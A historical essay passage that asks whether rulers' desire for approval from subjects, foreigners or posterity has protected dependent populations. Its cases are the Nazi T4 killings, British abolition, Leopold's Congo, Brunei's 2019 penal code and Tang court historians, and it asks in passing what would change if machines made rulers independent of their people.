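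Unrest moved Nicholas to make concessions. More than 400,000 workers across the empire went on strike that January, many of them because of the shooting. In October a general strike stopped the railways, and he promised civil liberties and an elected parliament. In November, with peasants burning manor houses, he agreed to end the payments for land that the 1861 settlement had imposed. The army mostly stayed loyal and put down the revolt. In 1907, when he felt safer, he dissolved the parliament and changed the electoral law to give landowners more seats.

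The marchers' loyalty did make the shooting far more shocking than an attack on rioters would have been, which helped to bring on the strikes. Losing goodwill was dangerous for Nicholas because the people who had stopped loving him ran the trains. People whose work nobody needed could have been just as disillusioned without causing him any trouble.

These dramatic failures may give too gloomy a picture. The tsars had an office for humble petitions, and they granted many requests for pardons, pensions and help in hardship. Small favours were easy to grant, and grateful families could tell others about them. So a dependent population might reasonably hope that its ruler would often be kind to individuals who asked politely, but it would have much less reason to expect him to change a policy he cared about.

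### The killing of disabled people in Nazi Germany

In the autumn of 1939 Hitler signed a note on his private stationery that authorised doctors to kill patients they judged incurable. The programme, later known as T4, moved patients from hospitals and homes to six gassing centres. By their own calculations, the organisers had murdered 70,273 people there by August 1941, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Bishop Condemns The Killing Of People With Disabilities*.

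These patients had almost no leverage of their own. The organisers wanted to be rid of them partly because they considered them a financial burden. Hospitals had to state on a form what work each patient did and whether anyone visited regularly. Historians including Maike Rotzoll and Gerrit Hohendorf later compared patients' files and found that those who did useful work had the best chance of surviving.

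At this stage, the regime's wish for Germans' approval led it to hide the killing but not to stop it. It passed no law authorizing it. Officials moved patients far from home, cremated the bodies at once and sent relatives death certificates with a false cause of death. They were sometimes careless, and told families that appendicitis had killed a man whose appendix had been removed years before.

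Paul Gerhard Braune, a Protestant pastor who ran care homes near Berlin, was one of a few people who objected early. He investigated the killings and sent Hitler a memorandum in July 1940. T4-Denkmal's *Church representatives* recounts that he spent three months in custody. He was released because the authorities could not try him without exposing the killings. He had already kept back patients in his own homes, but his private appeal to Hitler's conscience achieved nothing for the others.

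Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, protested publicly in a sermon on 3 August 1941, part of which survives in translation as *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon*. He told his congregation that the authorities were listing "unproductive" patients in order to kill them. He quoted the article of the penal code that made murder punishable by death, and said he had reported the planned killings to the state prosecutor and the police. He had heard nothing back, and 800 patients had already left the hospital at Warstein. He also warned that if people could kill the unproductive, nobody would be safe in old age, and neither would soldiers who came home badly wounded. Supporters copied the sermon and passed it round the country.

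Galen's argument gave people the regime needed a self-interested reason to oppose the killing. Few German families had a relative in an asylum, but nearly all expected to grow old, and in August 1941 many had a son fighting in the Soviet Union who might come home disabled.

Two letters from propaganda officials show how the regime reacted. In one, written on 12 August, an official called the sermon perhaps the strongest attack on Germany's political leadership in decades. He accused the bishop of telling mothers that the state would murder their wounded sons, and so presented Galen's warning about the future as a claim about the present. He advised against arresting Galen because he expected the Church to treat him as a martyr and other clergy to repeat his words. The official wanted permission to tell the public more about the programme and defend it.

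The next day another official, Tiessler, reported a conversation with Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Tiessler thought the only effective measure was to hang the bishop. Goebbels replied that only Hitler could decide that, but Goebbels worried that if Galen were hanged, the regime would lose the support of Münster, and perhaps of all Westphalia, for the rest of the war. Galen stayed free, but the regime persecuted a number of ordinary priests who read his sermon from their pulpits.

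On 24 August Hitler ordered a halt to the centrally organised killing. Historians disagree about why. The modern editors of von Galen's sermon credit public outrage and the churches' protests, and the historian Henry Friedlander also emphasised the public's knowledge and unease. The order came only three weeks after the sermon, two months into an enormous war in which Hitler needed to avoid trouble at home. The Holocaust Encyclopedia's *“Euthanasia” Killings* makes the weaker claim that the halt was a response "in part" to Galen.

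Others, including the historian Michael Burleigh, have stressed that the organisers had reached their target. In 1939 they had planned to kill about one German in a thousand, or 65,000 to 70,000 people, and by August 1941 they had slightly exceeded that number. They also had other uses for staff who knew how to kill with gas, and around a hundred of the programme's staff later worked at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, the camps in occupied Poland where the regime murdered well over a million Jews.

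Both explanations have weak points. Goebbels wrote in his diary in January 1941 that 40,000 patients were gone and 60,000 still had to go, so at least one leader expected a total of 100,000. Most of the staff who went to the camps left months after the halt, so Hitler probably did not stop the gassing in August to release them.

The officials' letters are good evidence that fear of public opinion saved the bishop. They are weaker evidence that it caused the halt, because neither writer proposed to stop the killing, and one wanted to win the public over to it. Still, a regime that worried about losing Westphalia's support over one bishop would presumably also have worried about what was upsetting his congregation. Public anger probably explains at least the timing of the order.

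The halt saved far fewer people than it first appeared to. The murder of disabled children continued throughout. In August 1942 doctors and nurses resumed the wider killing and concealed it more carefully, according to the Holocaust Encyclopedia. They starved patients, injected them with lethal drugs or left serious illnesses untreated in ordinary hospitals, where deaths attracted less notice than the disappearance of whole busloads of patients. Local authorities set the pace of the killing. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum puts the total number of deaths by 1945 at 250,000 or more. About 180,000 of these occurred outside the six gassing centres, though some came before the halt.

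The protest stopped the method of killing that people could see. It may have given some patients months or years of life, and a few of them survived the war. But the regime found that it could satisfy public opinion by hiding the killings better, and Galen's congregation could not count deaths in distant wards.

Throughout, the regime cared about the opinion of the patients' relatives and neighbours, and of Catholics in general, who supplied it with soldiers and workers. The victims' own opinion of Hitler made no difference. People without friends among the German public could expect even less protection. In September 1941, six weeks after his sermon, Galen wrote a letter endorsing the war against what he called the "Jewish-Bolshevik rulers in Moscow". German units in that war were already shooting Jews by the thousand.

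Goebbels expected to spare Bishop Galen only temporarily. He told Tiessler that it was wiser to keep up appearances with the churches during the war, and that revenge was a dish best enjoyed cold. Tiessler assumed that the regime would settle scores with Galen once the fighting was over. Both men thought public opinion would restrain them for as long as they needed Westphalia's soldiers and workers, and if machines could have replaced those people, they would not have had to wait.

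## How far wanting the approval of other rulers and foreigners has protected people

A ruler usually cannot tax, jail or frighten people in other countries. The German police, for example, could arrest a priest in Westphalia for reading out Galen's sermon, but they could do nothing about a newspaper editor in New York. A ruler therefore finds it harder to command foreigners' good opinion than his subjects', and he has less reason to suspect foreigners of flattery. Some foreigners are rulers too, so even Hegel's master could take their recognition seriously.

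In other ways, a ruler's desire for foreigners' approval is less likely to protect the people who depend on him. Foreigners see less of how he treats people at home, and they may not care. Other kings could envy Louis XIV's palace without caring whether his peasants had enough to eat. Foreigners can also withhold trade, loans and weapons, so a ruler who gives way to their protests may be protecting his income rather than seeking their approval.

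### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is probably the best evidence that a powerful country will give up a great deal for people who can offer it nothing in return. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half the world's sugar. Even so, Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in the colonies. The navy and British diplomats worked until 1867 to stop other countries' slavers.

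The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. About 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly of disease off West Africa. It led to a war scare with the United States, a short war with Brazil and a long quarrel with France over the right to search ships. Kaufmann and Pape put the economic cost at about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years:

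| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trading, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |

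(These items add up to 1.95%, while Kaufmann and Pape give a total of 1.78%, so the estimate is best treated as approximate.)

The government paid out only the first two items, which come to 0.14% a year. Rich countries later gave a larger share, 0.23%, in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. Most of the remaining cost is income that Britain would have earned had it kept slavery. The full cost is the relevant figure here, even though it may seem odd to praise a country for no longer profiting from slaves, because a ruler who is tempted to exploit people also has to forgo the profits to treat them well.

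The £20 million in compensation went to the slave owners, and the slaves received nothing. Most of them had to work for another four years as unpaid "apprentices". Progress against foreign slavers was slow, because a captain could usually escape the patrols by sailing under another country's flag. Ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. But the trade did end, and Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80% of it.

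### Honour as a motive for abolition

Many Britons thought slavery was wrong long before they did anything about it. *Moral Capital* (Brown, 2006), a history of the origins of British abolitionism, connects the change to the American Revolution. During the quarrel, American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters for keeping slaves. Neither side did much for the slaves at the time, but both had admitted that slavery was shameful. After Britain lost the war, opposing slavery became a way to show virtue, though it might have looked eccentric earlier. Abolition offered the British a way to recover the moral standing they felt they had lost.

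Brown does not think this made the abolitionists insincere. In an interview, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says that every abolitionist except perhaps the Quaker Anthony Benezet had some other purpose that mattered at least as much to them. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important of them in England, was in his early twenties when the movement began and expected it to make his name. He was the sort of ambitious man Lincoln worried about, and he won distinction by freeing slaves. Brown also says that none of the abolitionists took much interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves.

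The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives honour a still larger part in *The Honor Code* (2010). He told Big Think that honour is an entitlement to respect under some code, and that a person with a sense of honour cares about being entitled to that respect. He gave the example of the fraudster Bernard Madoff, who lacked this concern and won a place on charity boards by giving away money he didn't have. Appiah's view is close to Adam Smith's distinction between praise and praiseworthiness, except that a whole nation can share in the honour or disgrace.

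Appiah argues that honour contributed to British abolitionism in three ways. Britons cared about their country's reputation, the new industrial towns competed to send Parliament the earliest or largest petitions, and working people came to feel that slavery degraded all manual labour, including their own. The historian David Brion Davis, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, accepts that honour explains part of what historians had left unexplained. He adds that Napoleon's restoration of slavery gave Britain a chance to look better than its enemy. But he thinks Appiah puts too much weight on honour alone and neglects a real change in moral and religious belief.

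If national honour did help, it matters whose respect the British wanted. Foreigners gave them little respect at first. Americans and the French often suspected that the patrols were an excuse for controlling the seas, and French newspapers in the early 1840s were full of such accusations. Kaufmann and Pape found that the abolitionists carried on regardless, and that international politics affected British policy only slightly. By the 1840s the British state's prestige was tied to the cause, and opposition from abroad may have strengthened British determination to "show the world".

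So the campaign seems to be better evidence of self-regard than of a wish for foreign approval. The British wanted to deserve admiration and were fairly sure they knew what deserved it. This is encouraging in one respect, because self-regard can motivate people even when no one else is watching. But if so, foreign critics deserve little credit for the result.

Foreign opinion seems to have mattered more in another of Appiah's cases, the end of footbinding in China. For nearly a thousand years, families had crushed their daughters' feet to keep them tiny. In 1898, three years after Japan had defeated China, the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that nothing "makes us objects of ridicule so much as footbinding". In one conservative rural district south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. Kang also made a military argument,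 that women with bound feet had weak children, and missionaries and Chinese reformers had campaigned against the practice for years. Still, he evidently expected educated Chinese people to feel the ridicule, and it worked on them because they had begun to think the foreigners who mocked them had something to teach.

### Other explanations for abolition

Research including Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* has shown that the British slave system was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. This contradicts Eric Williams's earlier argument, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), that Britain abandoned slavery because its sugar colonies were in decline. If Williams were right, abolition would not be evidence that Britain acted from honour or conscience. Some historians still defend weaker economic explanations, but few now think that Britain acted to save money.

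Slaves also acted for themselves. In 1791 those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began the revolt that created Haiti. At first this probably delayed British abolition by linking it with revolution. But when slaves in Jamaica rose at the end of 1831, the authorities killed or executed several hundred of them, and white mobs destroyed the chapels of missionaries whom they blamed for the revolt, which outraged churchgoers in Britain. The abolitionist Thomas Buxton warned the House of Commons in 1832 of civil war in the colonies if slavery continued. Slaves therefore had some leverage, though many died using it, and loyal machines would remove that leverage.

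Kaufmann and Pape give most weight to religion and domestic politics. The core of the movement was Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Many believed that God punished whole nations for their sins. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen asked why England was suffering the calamities of war, and told his readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the source of God's anger. On this view God protected the slaves, so helping them was partly self-defence, but a ruler who did not fear God would not have this reason to help.

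Politicians also wanted the Dissenters' support. In 1791 and 1792 abolitionists collected about 390,000 signatures, more than the number of people who had elected Parliament. Conservatives eventually saw abolition as a fairly painless way to make their rule look more legitimate without giving more people the vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters and often held the balance between the parties. Governments that depended on them found it safer to continue the campaign than to stop it.

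But votes do not explain why the Dissenters cared, or why others supported them. The campaign cost British consumers and taxpayers money, as its opponents publicly pointed out. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan of the votes in Parliament on whether to end the naval patrols, which found that members supported the patrols mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. Moral conviction, including a wish for national honour, can move a powerful country to help people it does not need. It did so in a country where ordinary citizens could organise, petition and eventually vote. A sole ruler with the same convictions could do as much, but one without them would not face political pressure from groups like the Dissenters.

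### Leopold II and the Congo

By the later nineteenth century, Britain and its imitators had made opposition to slavery respectable throughout Europe, and King Leopold II of Belgium used that cause to acquire a colony. In 1876 he invited explorers and geographers to Brussels and spoke of bringing civilisation to central Africa and ending the slave trade there. He then set up a series of charitable-sounding associations that he controlled. The United States recognised one association's claim to the Congo in 1884, and the European powers had done the same by early 1885. They had selfish reasons too, since Leopold promised free trade and each of them preferred a small country's king to a serious rival. His reputation as a philanthropist made the choice easier to defend.

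Leopold was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, but he ruled the Congo Free State with almost no limits on his power and never went there. From the early 1890s his officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to bring in ivory and wild rubber. Soldiers held women hostage until their husbands brought back enough rubber. They burned villages that resisted and killed the inhabitants. They also cut off hands, often to prove to their officers that they had not wasted cartridges.

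Nobody knows how many people died, because there was no census. Adam Hochschild, in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), gives the best-known figure, a fall in population of about ten million between 1880 and 1920. Other scholars think the fall was between one and five million, and even the lowest of these estimates would be a catastrophe. All the estimates include deaths from hunger and disease as well as children who were never born, and Hochschild's also covers some years after Leopold's rule.

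In 1890 George Washington Williams, a Black American historian, travelled through the Congo and wrote Leopold an open letter accusing his state of murder, kidnapping and slavery. Leopold's supporters attacked Williams's character, Williams died the next year, and little changed. Missionaries sent home reports of atrocities through the 1890s.

The campaign became much stronger after Edmund Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company, noticed that its ships brought rubber and ivory from the Congo but took back mainly guns, ammunition and officers, and very little that could have paid for the cargo. He concluded that the workers must be slaves. In 1903 the House of Commons asked the government to raise the matter with other powers, and the British consul, Roger Casement, went up the Congo River to investigate. The government published his report in February 1904, and Morel founded the Congo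 Reform Association the following month.

Leopold cared enough about his reputation to spend heavily on defending it. He paid journalists and hired lobbyists in the United States. He also sent out a commission of inquiry, presumably expecting it to clear him, but in 1905 it confirmed most of what Casement had found. Belgium took over the colony in November 1908, 18 years after Williams's letter and almost five years after Casement's report.

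A wish to look humane helped Leopold acquire the Congo, but there is little sign that it made him kinder while he ruled. He answered criticism mostly with publicity, and the Congolese benefited only when other people, helped by the exposure of his rule, removed him. Belgian politicians, some of whom had attacked his rule themselves, had reason to worry about a quarrel with Britain, a guarantor of their country's neutrality. Leopold's monopolies had also shut out British traders. Belgium treated him gently, taking on the colony's debts, paying for some of his building projects and promising him another 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices. Forced labour continued after 1908, though the worst violence declined.

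The French colony next door is a discouraging comparison. French companies there used similar methods to collect rubber, including taking hostages. In 1905 the French government sent the explorer Pierre de Brazza to investigate, and he died on the way home. Officials printed a handful of copies of the report and kept it secret. Britain had just settled its colonial disputes with France and wanted its friendship, and no campaign comparable to Morel's forced France to change its policy.

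Machines that collected the rubber would have removed Leopold's reason for taking hostages, though he might still have wanted the land.

### What happens after governments are shamed

Human rights groups now routinely do what Morel did, and political scientists have tried to measure the results. In *Sticks and Stones*, Hafner-Burton (2008) studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She measured publicity by counting Amnesty International's reports and press releases, articles about human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and condemnations by the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then compared each country's abuses in the following year with the level expected from its past abuses, wealth, population, form of government and wars.

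Hafner-Burton measured political terror, such as murder, torture and disappearances, and the denial of political rights, such as fair elections. After criticism, governments often held elections or passed laws that improved political rights, but terror usually continued and sometimes got worse.

The effects Hafner-Burton found are small. Criticism from one more of the three sources was associated with a rise of 0.055 points in terror and a fall of 0.019 points in abuses of political rights, but chance could easily explain either. When she looked at particular kinds of terror, she found that torture and disappearances rose by more than chance would readily explain. A method meant to account for how critics choose their targets gave a larger improvement in political rights, but that result was also uncertain. The safest reading is that shaming did not reduce terror in these countries. She looked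 as far as ten years ahead and never found a clear reduction. After criticism, democracies did no better than dictatorships, and governments that had signed the UN's treaty against torture did no better than those that had not.

She offers two explanations. Some leaders want to improve but find it easier to change a law than to control police or militias. Others swap one abuse for another. They hold an election to please foreigners, then have voters and opponents beaten so that the election changes nothing. Nigeria's military ruler Sani Abacha did something like this in the 1990s, when he held local elections and made other marginal improvements while his forces terrorised people to keep them from the polls. In 1995 he ignored American and European appeals and hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other campaigners. The criticism still bothered him enough that he put out a book and video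 called *Not in Our Character* to claim that foreign propaganda had invented Nigeria's bad image.

Later work on the UN Human Rights Council, which replaced the commission, similarly found that when the council condemned one kind of physical abuse, that abuse tended to decline while other violations increased. For example, a ruler who wants foreigners to stop complaining about prisoners' disappearances can end the disappearances and torture the prisoners instead.

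These figures don't prove that shaming causes harm. Critics speak up when a country is sliding into crisis, and it might have become more violent anyway. Hafner-Burton acknowledges that the abuses might have been worse without the criticism. Comparing countries before and after criticism also misses the governments that behaved well because they feared it. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* argues that most of the benefit comes from this threat, which it measures by how closely activists and journalists monitor a country. If the argument is right, studying shamed governments reveals little about how much abuse the threat prevents, just as studying convicted burglars reveals little about how many people the law deters.

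Shaming also seems to work better when combined with other pressure. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes research by Murdie and Davis on about 130 states between 1992 and 2004, which links improvements to shaming combined with pressure from other outsiders and the presence of many human rights groups inside the country. A fully dependent population might have no such groups, or only groups that the ruler tolerated.

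The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. Terman (2023) uses cross-national data, survey experiments and case studies in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* to argue that enemies are quick to condemn abuses but often provoke defiance, while allies are the most effective critics but are often unwilling to impose serious penalties. A ruler can more easily tell his people that criticism is an insult to the nation when it comes from an enemy than when it comes from a friend. Lee (2023) reports in *Q&A* that Terman had earlier worked for a human rights organisation focused on women in Muslim-majority countries, where she found that shaming was often counterproductive.

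Steinert and Smidt (2025) found that when local organisations complain to international bodies and those bodies then criticise the government, the criticism increases repression of the organisations. Their evidence came from comparisons between countries, a survey of organisations and media reports. Such complaints contain names and details that a government can use to find the people who made them. According to a summary by PoliSciData, the danger exists in democracies as well as dictatorships. Other researchers have found that human rights in a country improve overall after such complaints. Both findings could be true, since many people might benefit even if those who complained are imprisoned.

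Criticism seems to damage reputations. *Champions and Pariahs* describes an American survey experiment in which one foreign country criticised another for violating human rights. Americans then thought less of the accused country and more of its accuser, though the effects depended on the United States' relations with both. Governments can therefore benefit from shaming others even when it doesn't help the victims. *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home* (2025) adds that governments may go on criticising others because it improves their standing with their own voters. This gives a dependent population some hope of finding foreign advocates, but those advocates may stop once they have made their point.

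### Brunei in 2019

Sultan Hassanal Bolkiah of Brunei is one of the few living rulers who need almost nothing from their people. He has absolute power over fewer than half a million subjects, and oil and gas pay for the state. On 3 April 2019 his government brought into force the last parts of an Islamic penal code. The code allowed death by stoning for adultery and for sex between men, and amputation for theft.

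Foreign governments and the United Nations objected. The actor George Clooney called for a boycott of nine luxury hotels in Europe and the United States that belonged to Brunei's investment agency, and several companies cancelled events there. On 5 May, days before a scheduled UN review of Brunei's human rights record, the sultan said in a speech that Brunei had in practice suspended executions for more than two decades and would apply the same moratorium to the new code. He defended the code itself and blamed the protests on misperceptions. His office released an official English translation of the speech, which it did not normally do, so he evidently wanted foreigners to hear it.

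The moratorium seems to have held. Human rights monitors have not reported any executions or stonings since, and Amnesty International still counts Brunei among the countries that have abolished the death penalty in practice. But the code remains law, so a later sultan could enforce it without passing a new one. The moratorium also does not cover punishments such as whipping. In the same speech the sultan promised to ratify the UN treaty against torture, which Brunei had signed in 2015, but other governments were still urging Brunei to do so at its next UN review in 2024.

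The sultan may never have meant to stone anyone. Brunei's last known execution was in 1957, and he may have wanted the law mainly as a public sign of piety. In that case, he promised the protesters only what he already intended. Even so, a promise made to the whole world is awkward to break, and gay people in Brunei are presumably safer with it than without it.

His motives are also hard to separate. A hotel boycott could hardly have threatened one of the richest men in the world, so embarrassment is a plausible explanation. But Brunei also sells gas and invests money abroad, and it pays for a battalion of British Gurkhas to stay in the country. The sultan therefore had practical reasons to avoid becoming an outcast, which a ruler with a robot army and a self-sufficient economy would not have.

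At best, the case fits Smith's suggestion that people mind blame more than they enjoy praise. Stoning horrified foreigners, and the sultan gave it up. They paid much less attention to Brunei's lack of elections or free newspapers, and he did nothing about either.

### A ruler without peers

In all these cases, the critics lived where the ruler could not reach them. If one person ruled the world, everyone would be his subject and within his reach, and like Xenophon's Hiero, he could not trust their praise.

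A small circle of rulers would be better only if some of them behaved differently from the others. Rulers who all neglect their people have no reason to embarrass one another over it, and any who did would invite questions about himself. Hafner-Burton remarks that the UN Commission on Human Rights lacked legitimacy because so many of its members were despots. Friendship between rulers can also discourage criticism. Kim (2026), in *International and Domestic Determinants of Interstate Human Rights Shaming*, notes that earlier research found governments less willing to criticise states on their own side, which is consistent with Britain's mild treatment of the French Congo. Kim argues that principle and domestic politics also influence who gets criticised, but they can do so only where a government has principles or voters to answer to.

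Rivalry between rulers can help protect people. During the Cold War, Soviet propaganda often drew attention to racial segregation in the United States. In 1952 the American government urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools, partly because segregation was harming the country's reputation abroad. The two powers were competing for the good opinion of people in Asia and Africa, many of whom had just become independent and could choose a side. Two rulers who had divided the whole world between them would lack this reason to treat people better, because there would be no independent people left to win over.

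The number of rulers may matter less than whether any of them leaves people free to speak. Clarkson and Morel were private citizens, and Morel was a clerk when he began, but they could publish what they found, and their governments had to take some account of the public that read it. If machines made every government independent of its people, someone like Morel could still notice what ships were carrying, but he would need one ruler who let him publish it and another who cared that it was published.

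## How far fear of posterity's judgement has protected people

A ruler can jail his subjects and buy off other rulers, but he can do neither to people who are not born yet. If he wants them to think well of him, it seems he has to deserve it. Even someone who ruled the whole world and had no peers left to impress would still be judged by later generations.

A ruler will never learn how posterity judges him. He has to guess, with help from the same courtiers who flatter him about everything else.

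### Fame and the American founders

Alexander Hamilton made the best-known claim for this motive in *Federalist 72* (1788), while arguing against term limits for American presidents. He called the love of fame "the ruling passion of the noblest minds" and thought it could lead a president to take on long and difficult projects for the public benefit. He argued that a president who knew he had to leave before finishing such projects would not start them, because his reputation would then depend on successors who might be incompetent or hostile. Hamilton thought that people could usually expect such a president to do no harm, at most.

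Hamilton's president could stay in office only if voters kept re-electing him. Hamilton did not discuss what the love of fame would do in someone nobody could remove, although his argument on its own sounds like a reason to let a ruler stay for life.

In *Fame and the Founding Fathers*, the historian Douglass Adair (1974) used the same motive to explain the founders. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, Adair argued that their desire for fame was self-interested but went together with a belief that posterity's regard was the real test of a man's worth. They thought about posterity a great deal. ISI's *Founders Famous and Forgotten* reports that John Adams fretted over whether he would get the recognition he deserved, and that Thomas Jefferson, in his last winter, asked James Madison to take care of him when he was dead.

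Adair also pointed to the essayist Francis Bacon's ranking of the honours open to rulers. Bacon put first the founders of states, among whom he counted Julius Caesar. Lawgivers came next, followed by liberators, rulers who extended or defended their territory, and finally those who governed justly and made their own times good. A ruler who took this ranking seriously would see more glory in founding a state than in keeping people fed.

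George Washington is the usual example of love of fame doing good. In December 1783, after winning the war against Britain, he gave up command of the army and went home to his farm. King George III reportedly said that this would make him the greatest man in the world. Washington gave up power again in 1797, after two terms as president, although the law allowed a third.

Washington had other reasons to step down. He was tired, he loved Mount Vernon, and it is unclear whether the army or the states would have obeyed a dictator. But plenty of victorious generals have held on to power. Washington cared about his reputation, and he probably found it easier to give up power because he expected the world to admire him for it.

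Washington's slaves at Mount Vernon were more like a dependent population than the free citizens whose republic he preserved were. While he was president he lived in Philadelphia, and Pennsylvania law let slaves brought into the state by their owners claim their freedom after six months. He sent his household slaves out of the state before the time was up, and in 1791 he told his secretary to find a pretext that would deceive both them and the public. In this case his concern for his reputation led him to hide what he was doing.

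The people George Washington enslaved worked for him until he died, but his will freed the 123 or so he owned himself, with support for the old and schooling for the children. This was to take effect when his wife died, though she freed them early, in 1801. He could not legally free the others, who belonged to the estate of her first husband. He had come to dislike slavery, and he could expect the public to read the will, so conscience and fame may both have moved him.

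### Historians in other galaxies

In his Astral Codex Ten post about moon ownership, Scott Alexander supposes that people will settle millions of galaxies and still remember Earth as a special time and place. A vast number of historians would then study the few people who were alive when advanced AI arrived. They could cover nearly all of them, because colony ships would carry copies of the whole 2026 internet. His example is St Veronica, who in Christian tradition gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face on the way to the crucifixion. Nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem at the time, but Veronica has a feast day, a chapel in the city and churches around the world.

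For Alexander's well-off readers, this is a cheerful reason to do something generous. It should apply even more to a ruler, whom later historians would study more closely than almost anyone. But by the post's account, nearly anything can bring fame. Alexander notes that Pontius Pilate has immortality of a sort, and that people still joke about a merchant who sold bad copper thousands of years ago. Someone who mainly wants the world to know his name, like the ambitious man Lincoln warned about, could achieve that through cruelty as well as through kindness.

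Veronica is also an awkward example because people may be honouring an act that never happened. The Gospels do not mention her, and the story took its familiar form only in the Middle Ages. Historians with a complete archive should do better, provided that nobody has tampered with it. Alexander jokingly places them in a supercluster of galaxies that belongs to Dario Amodei, and historians who live on somebody's property might hesitate to criticise him.

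### The Chinese court historians

Imperial China built an institution around rulers' fear of posterity. Its historians were supposed to praise good conduct and blame bad conduct, so that later rulers could learn from both. Chaussende (2012), in *Le Bureau de l'histoire en Chine sous la dynastie des Tang (618-907)*, quotes a Tang rule that official historians must neither give undeserved praise nor hide wrongdoing.

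Much of their material came from court diaries. One group of officials recorded what the emperor did at formal assemblies and another recorded what he said, as the historian Denis Twitchett explains in *The Court Diaries (Ch'i-chü chu)* (1992). Every three months the record of his acts went to the history office. By custom, the emperor could not read it.

Historians had good reason to want protection from the powerful people they wrote about. According to an ancient chronicle, a minister named Cui Zhu killed the ruler of the state of Qi in 548 BC, and the court historian wrote that Cui had murdered his lord. Cui executed him, then two of his brothers who wrote the same thing. He gave up when another brother wrote it too. Sima Qian, whose history became the model for later ones, angered the emperor by defending a general who had surrendered. China Books Review (2025) describes how he endured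 mutilation and disgrace to finish the book.

The most famous test of the custom that rulers did not read the diary kept of their conduct came under Taizong, who reigned from 626 to 649 and whom later generations treated as a model emperor. He had taken the throne by killing two of his brothers, one of them the crown prince, and forcing his father to abdicate. In 642, according to a passage translated in Taiwan Review's *Historians of Sung* (1969), he asked the official Chu Suiliang whether he could see the diary. Chu replied that historians recorded everything good and bad in the hope that the ruler would not dare to do evil, and that he had never heard of a ruler reading the diary. Taizong asked whether Chu recorded his misdeeds too. Chu said that this was his job, and another official added that if Chu did not, everyone else in the empire would.

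By then Taizong may already have got round the custom. In the account that Chaussende translates, he asked his minister Fang Xuanling in 640 and promised to correct any faults he read about. Fang's staff condensed the official history into a chronicle and gave him that. When Taizong reached the day of the killings, he found the wording evasive. He compared himself with two admired men of antiquity who had killed their own brothers for the good of the state, and told the historians to cut the embellishment and write plainly. (Sun (2026), in *The Ghosts of Xuanwu Gate*, dates his first request to 635 and says that he eventually saw the diaries themselves.)

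Taizong did not ask the historians to leave the killings out, but he had told them his reasons, and they could hardly write that he was wrong. Sun points out that the official histories portray the dead crown prince as a talentless womaniser, while a surviving account by a scribe at his father's court shows him leading troops and planning battles. The historian Sima Guang, writing under the later Song dynasty, warned that Taizong's historians must have exaggerated or covered things up, but he relied on their work because he had nothing better. Twitchett adds, in *The Veritable Records (Shih-lu)* (1992), that early Tang rulers who ordered chronicles of their own reigns always had a political purpose.

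The custom that emperors did not read the diarists' notes weakened slowly. In 839 Emperor Wenzong began to read the notes of an official, Wei Mo. Wei objected that if emperors read the notes, historians would have to distort their accounts, and later ages could not believe them. Wenzong stopped, though he admitted that he had looked once before. Under the Song, which came to power in 960, the diarists had to submit their notes to the emperor, and according to Taiwan Review the notes were much less valuable from then on.

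Emperors and officials could also influence the history less openly. Taizong settled many important matters in private meetings away from the diarists, according to Twitchett's *The Record of Administrative Affairs (Shih-cheng chi)*, until one of them began recording those meetings too. Liu Zhiji, who resigned from the history office in the early eighth century, complained that the whole court knew about a critical phrase almost before the writer had put down his brush. One of his superiors told the historians to be frank, and another told them to conceal wrongdoing.

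It is hard to tell whether any of this made emperors behave better. Taizong did listen to critics, and his subjects sometimes benefited. In 634 a local official complained that palace works at Luoyang were a burden on the people there. Taizong was furious, but his adviser Wei Zheng intervened, and Taizong rewarded the official. After a flood in 637 he demolished a palace and gave the materials to the victims. But McMullen (2013), in *The Big Cats Will Play*, finds that he typically thanked a critic, gave him a present and ignored the advice. He kept building palaces even though he condemned the previous dynasty's palaces as extravagant.

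Taizong also became less interested in discussion. A collection of his conversations contains 86 occasions on which he addressed his officials as a group. Nearly a quarter of them come from the first two years of his reign, only ten from after 642 and none from after 645. In 638 Wei Zheng told him that he had grown less willing to hear dissent. The diarists were still at work, so their presence was evidently not enough to keep him listening. He may have listened less because he felt safer from being overthrown. He had helped to overthrow the previous dynasty himself, and his advisers used to remind him that a ruler is like a boat and his people the water, which can carry the boat or capsize it.

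McMullen stresses that even the favourable evidence is biased. Most of what historians know about Taizong comes from scholars at his court and their successors, who had good reason to show a great emperor taking advice from scholars.

### Hiding the evidence

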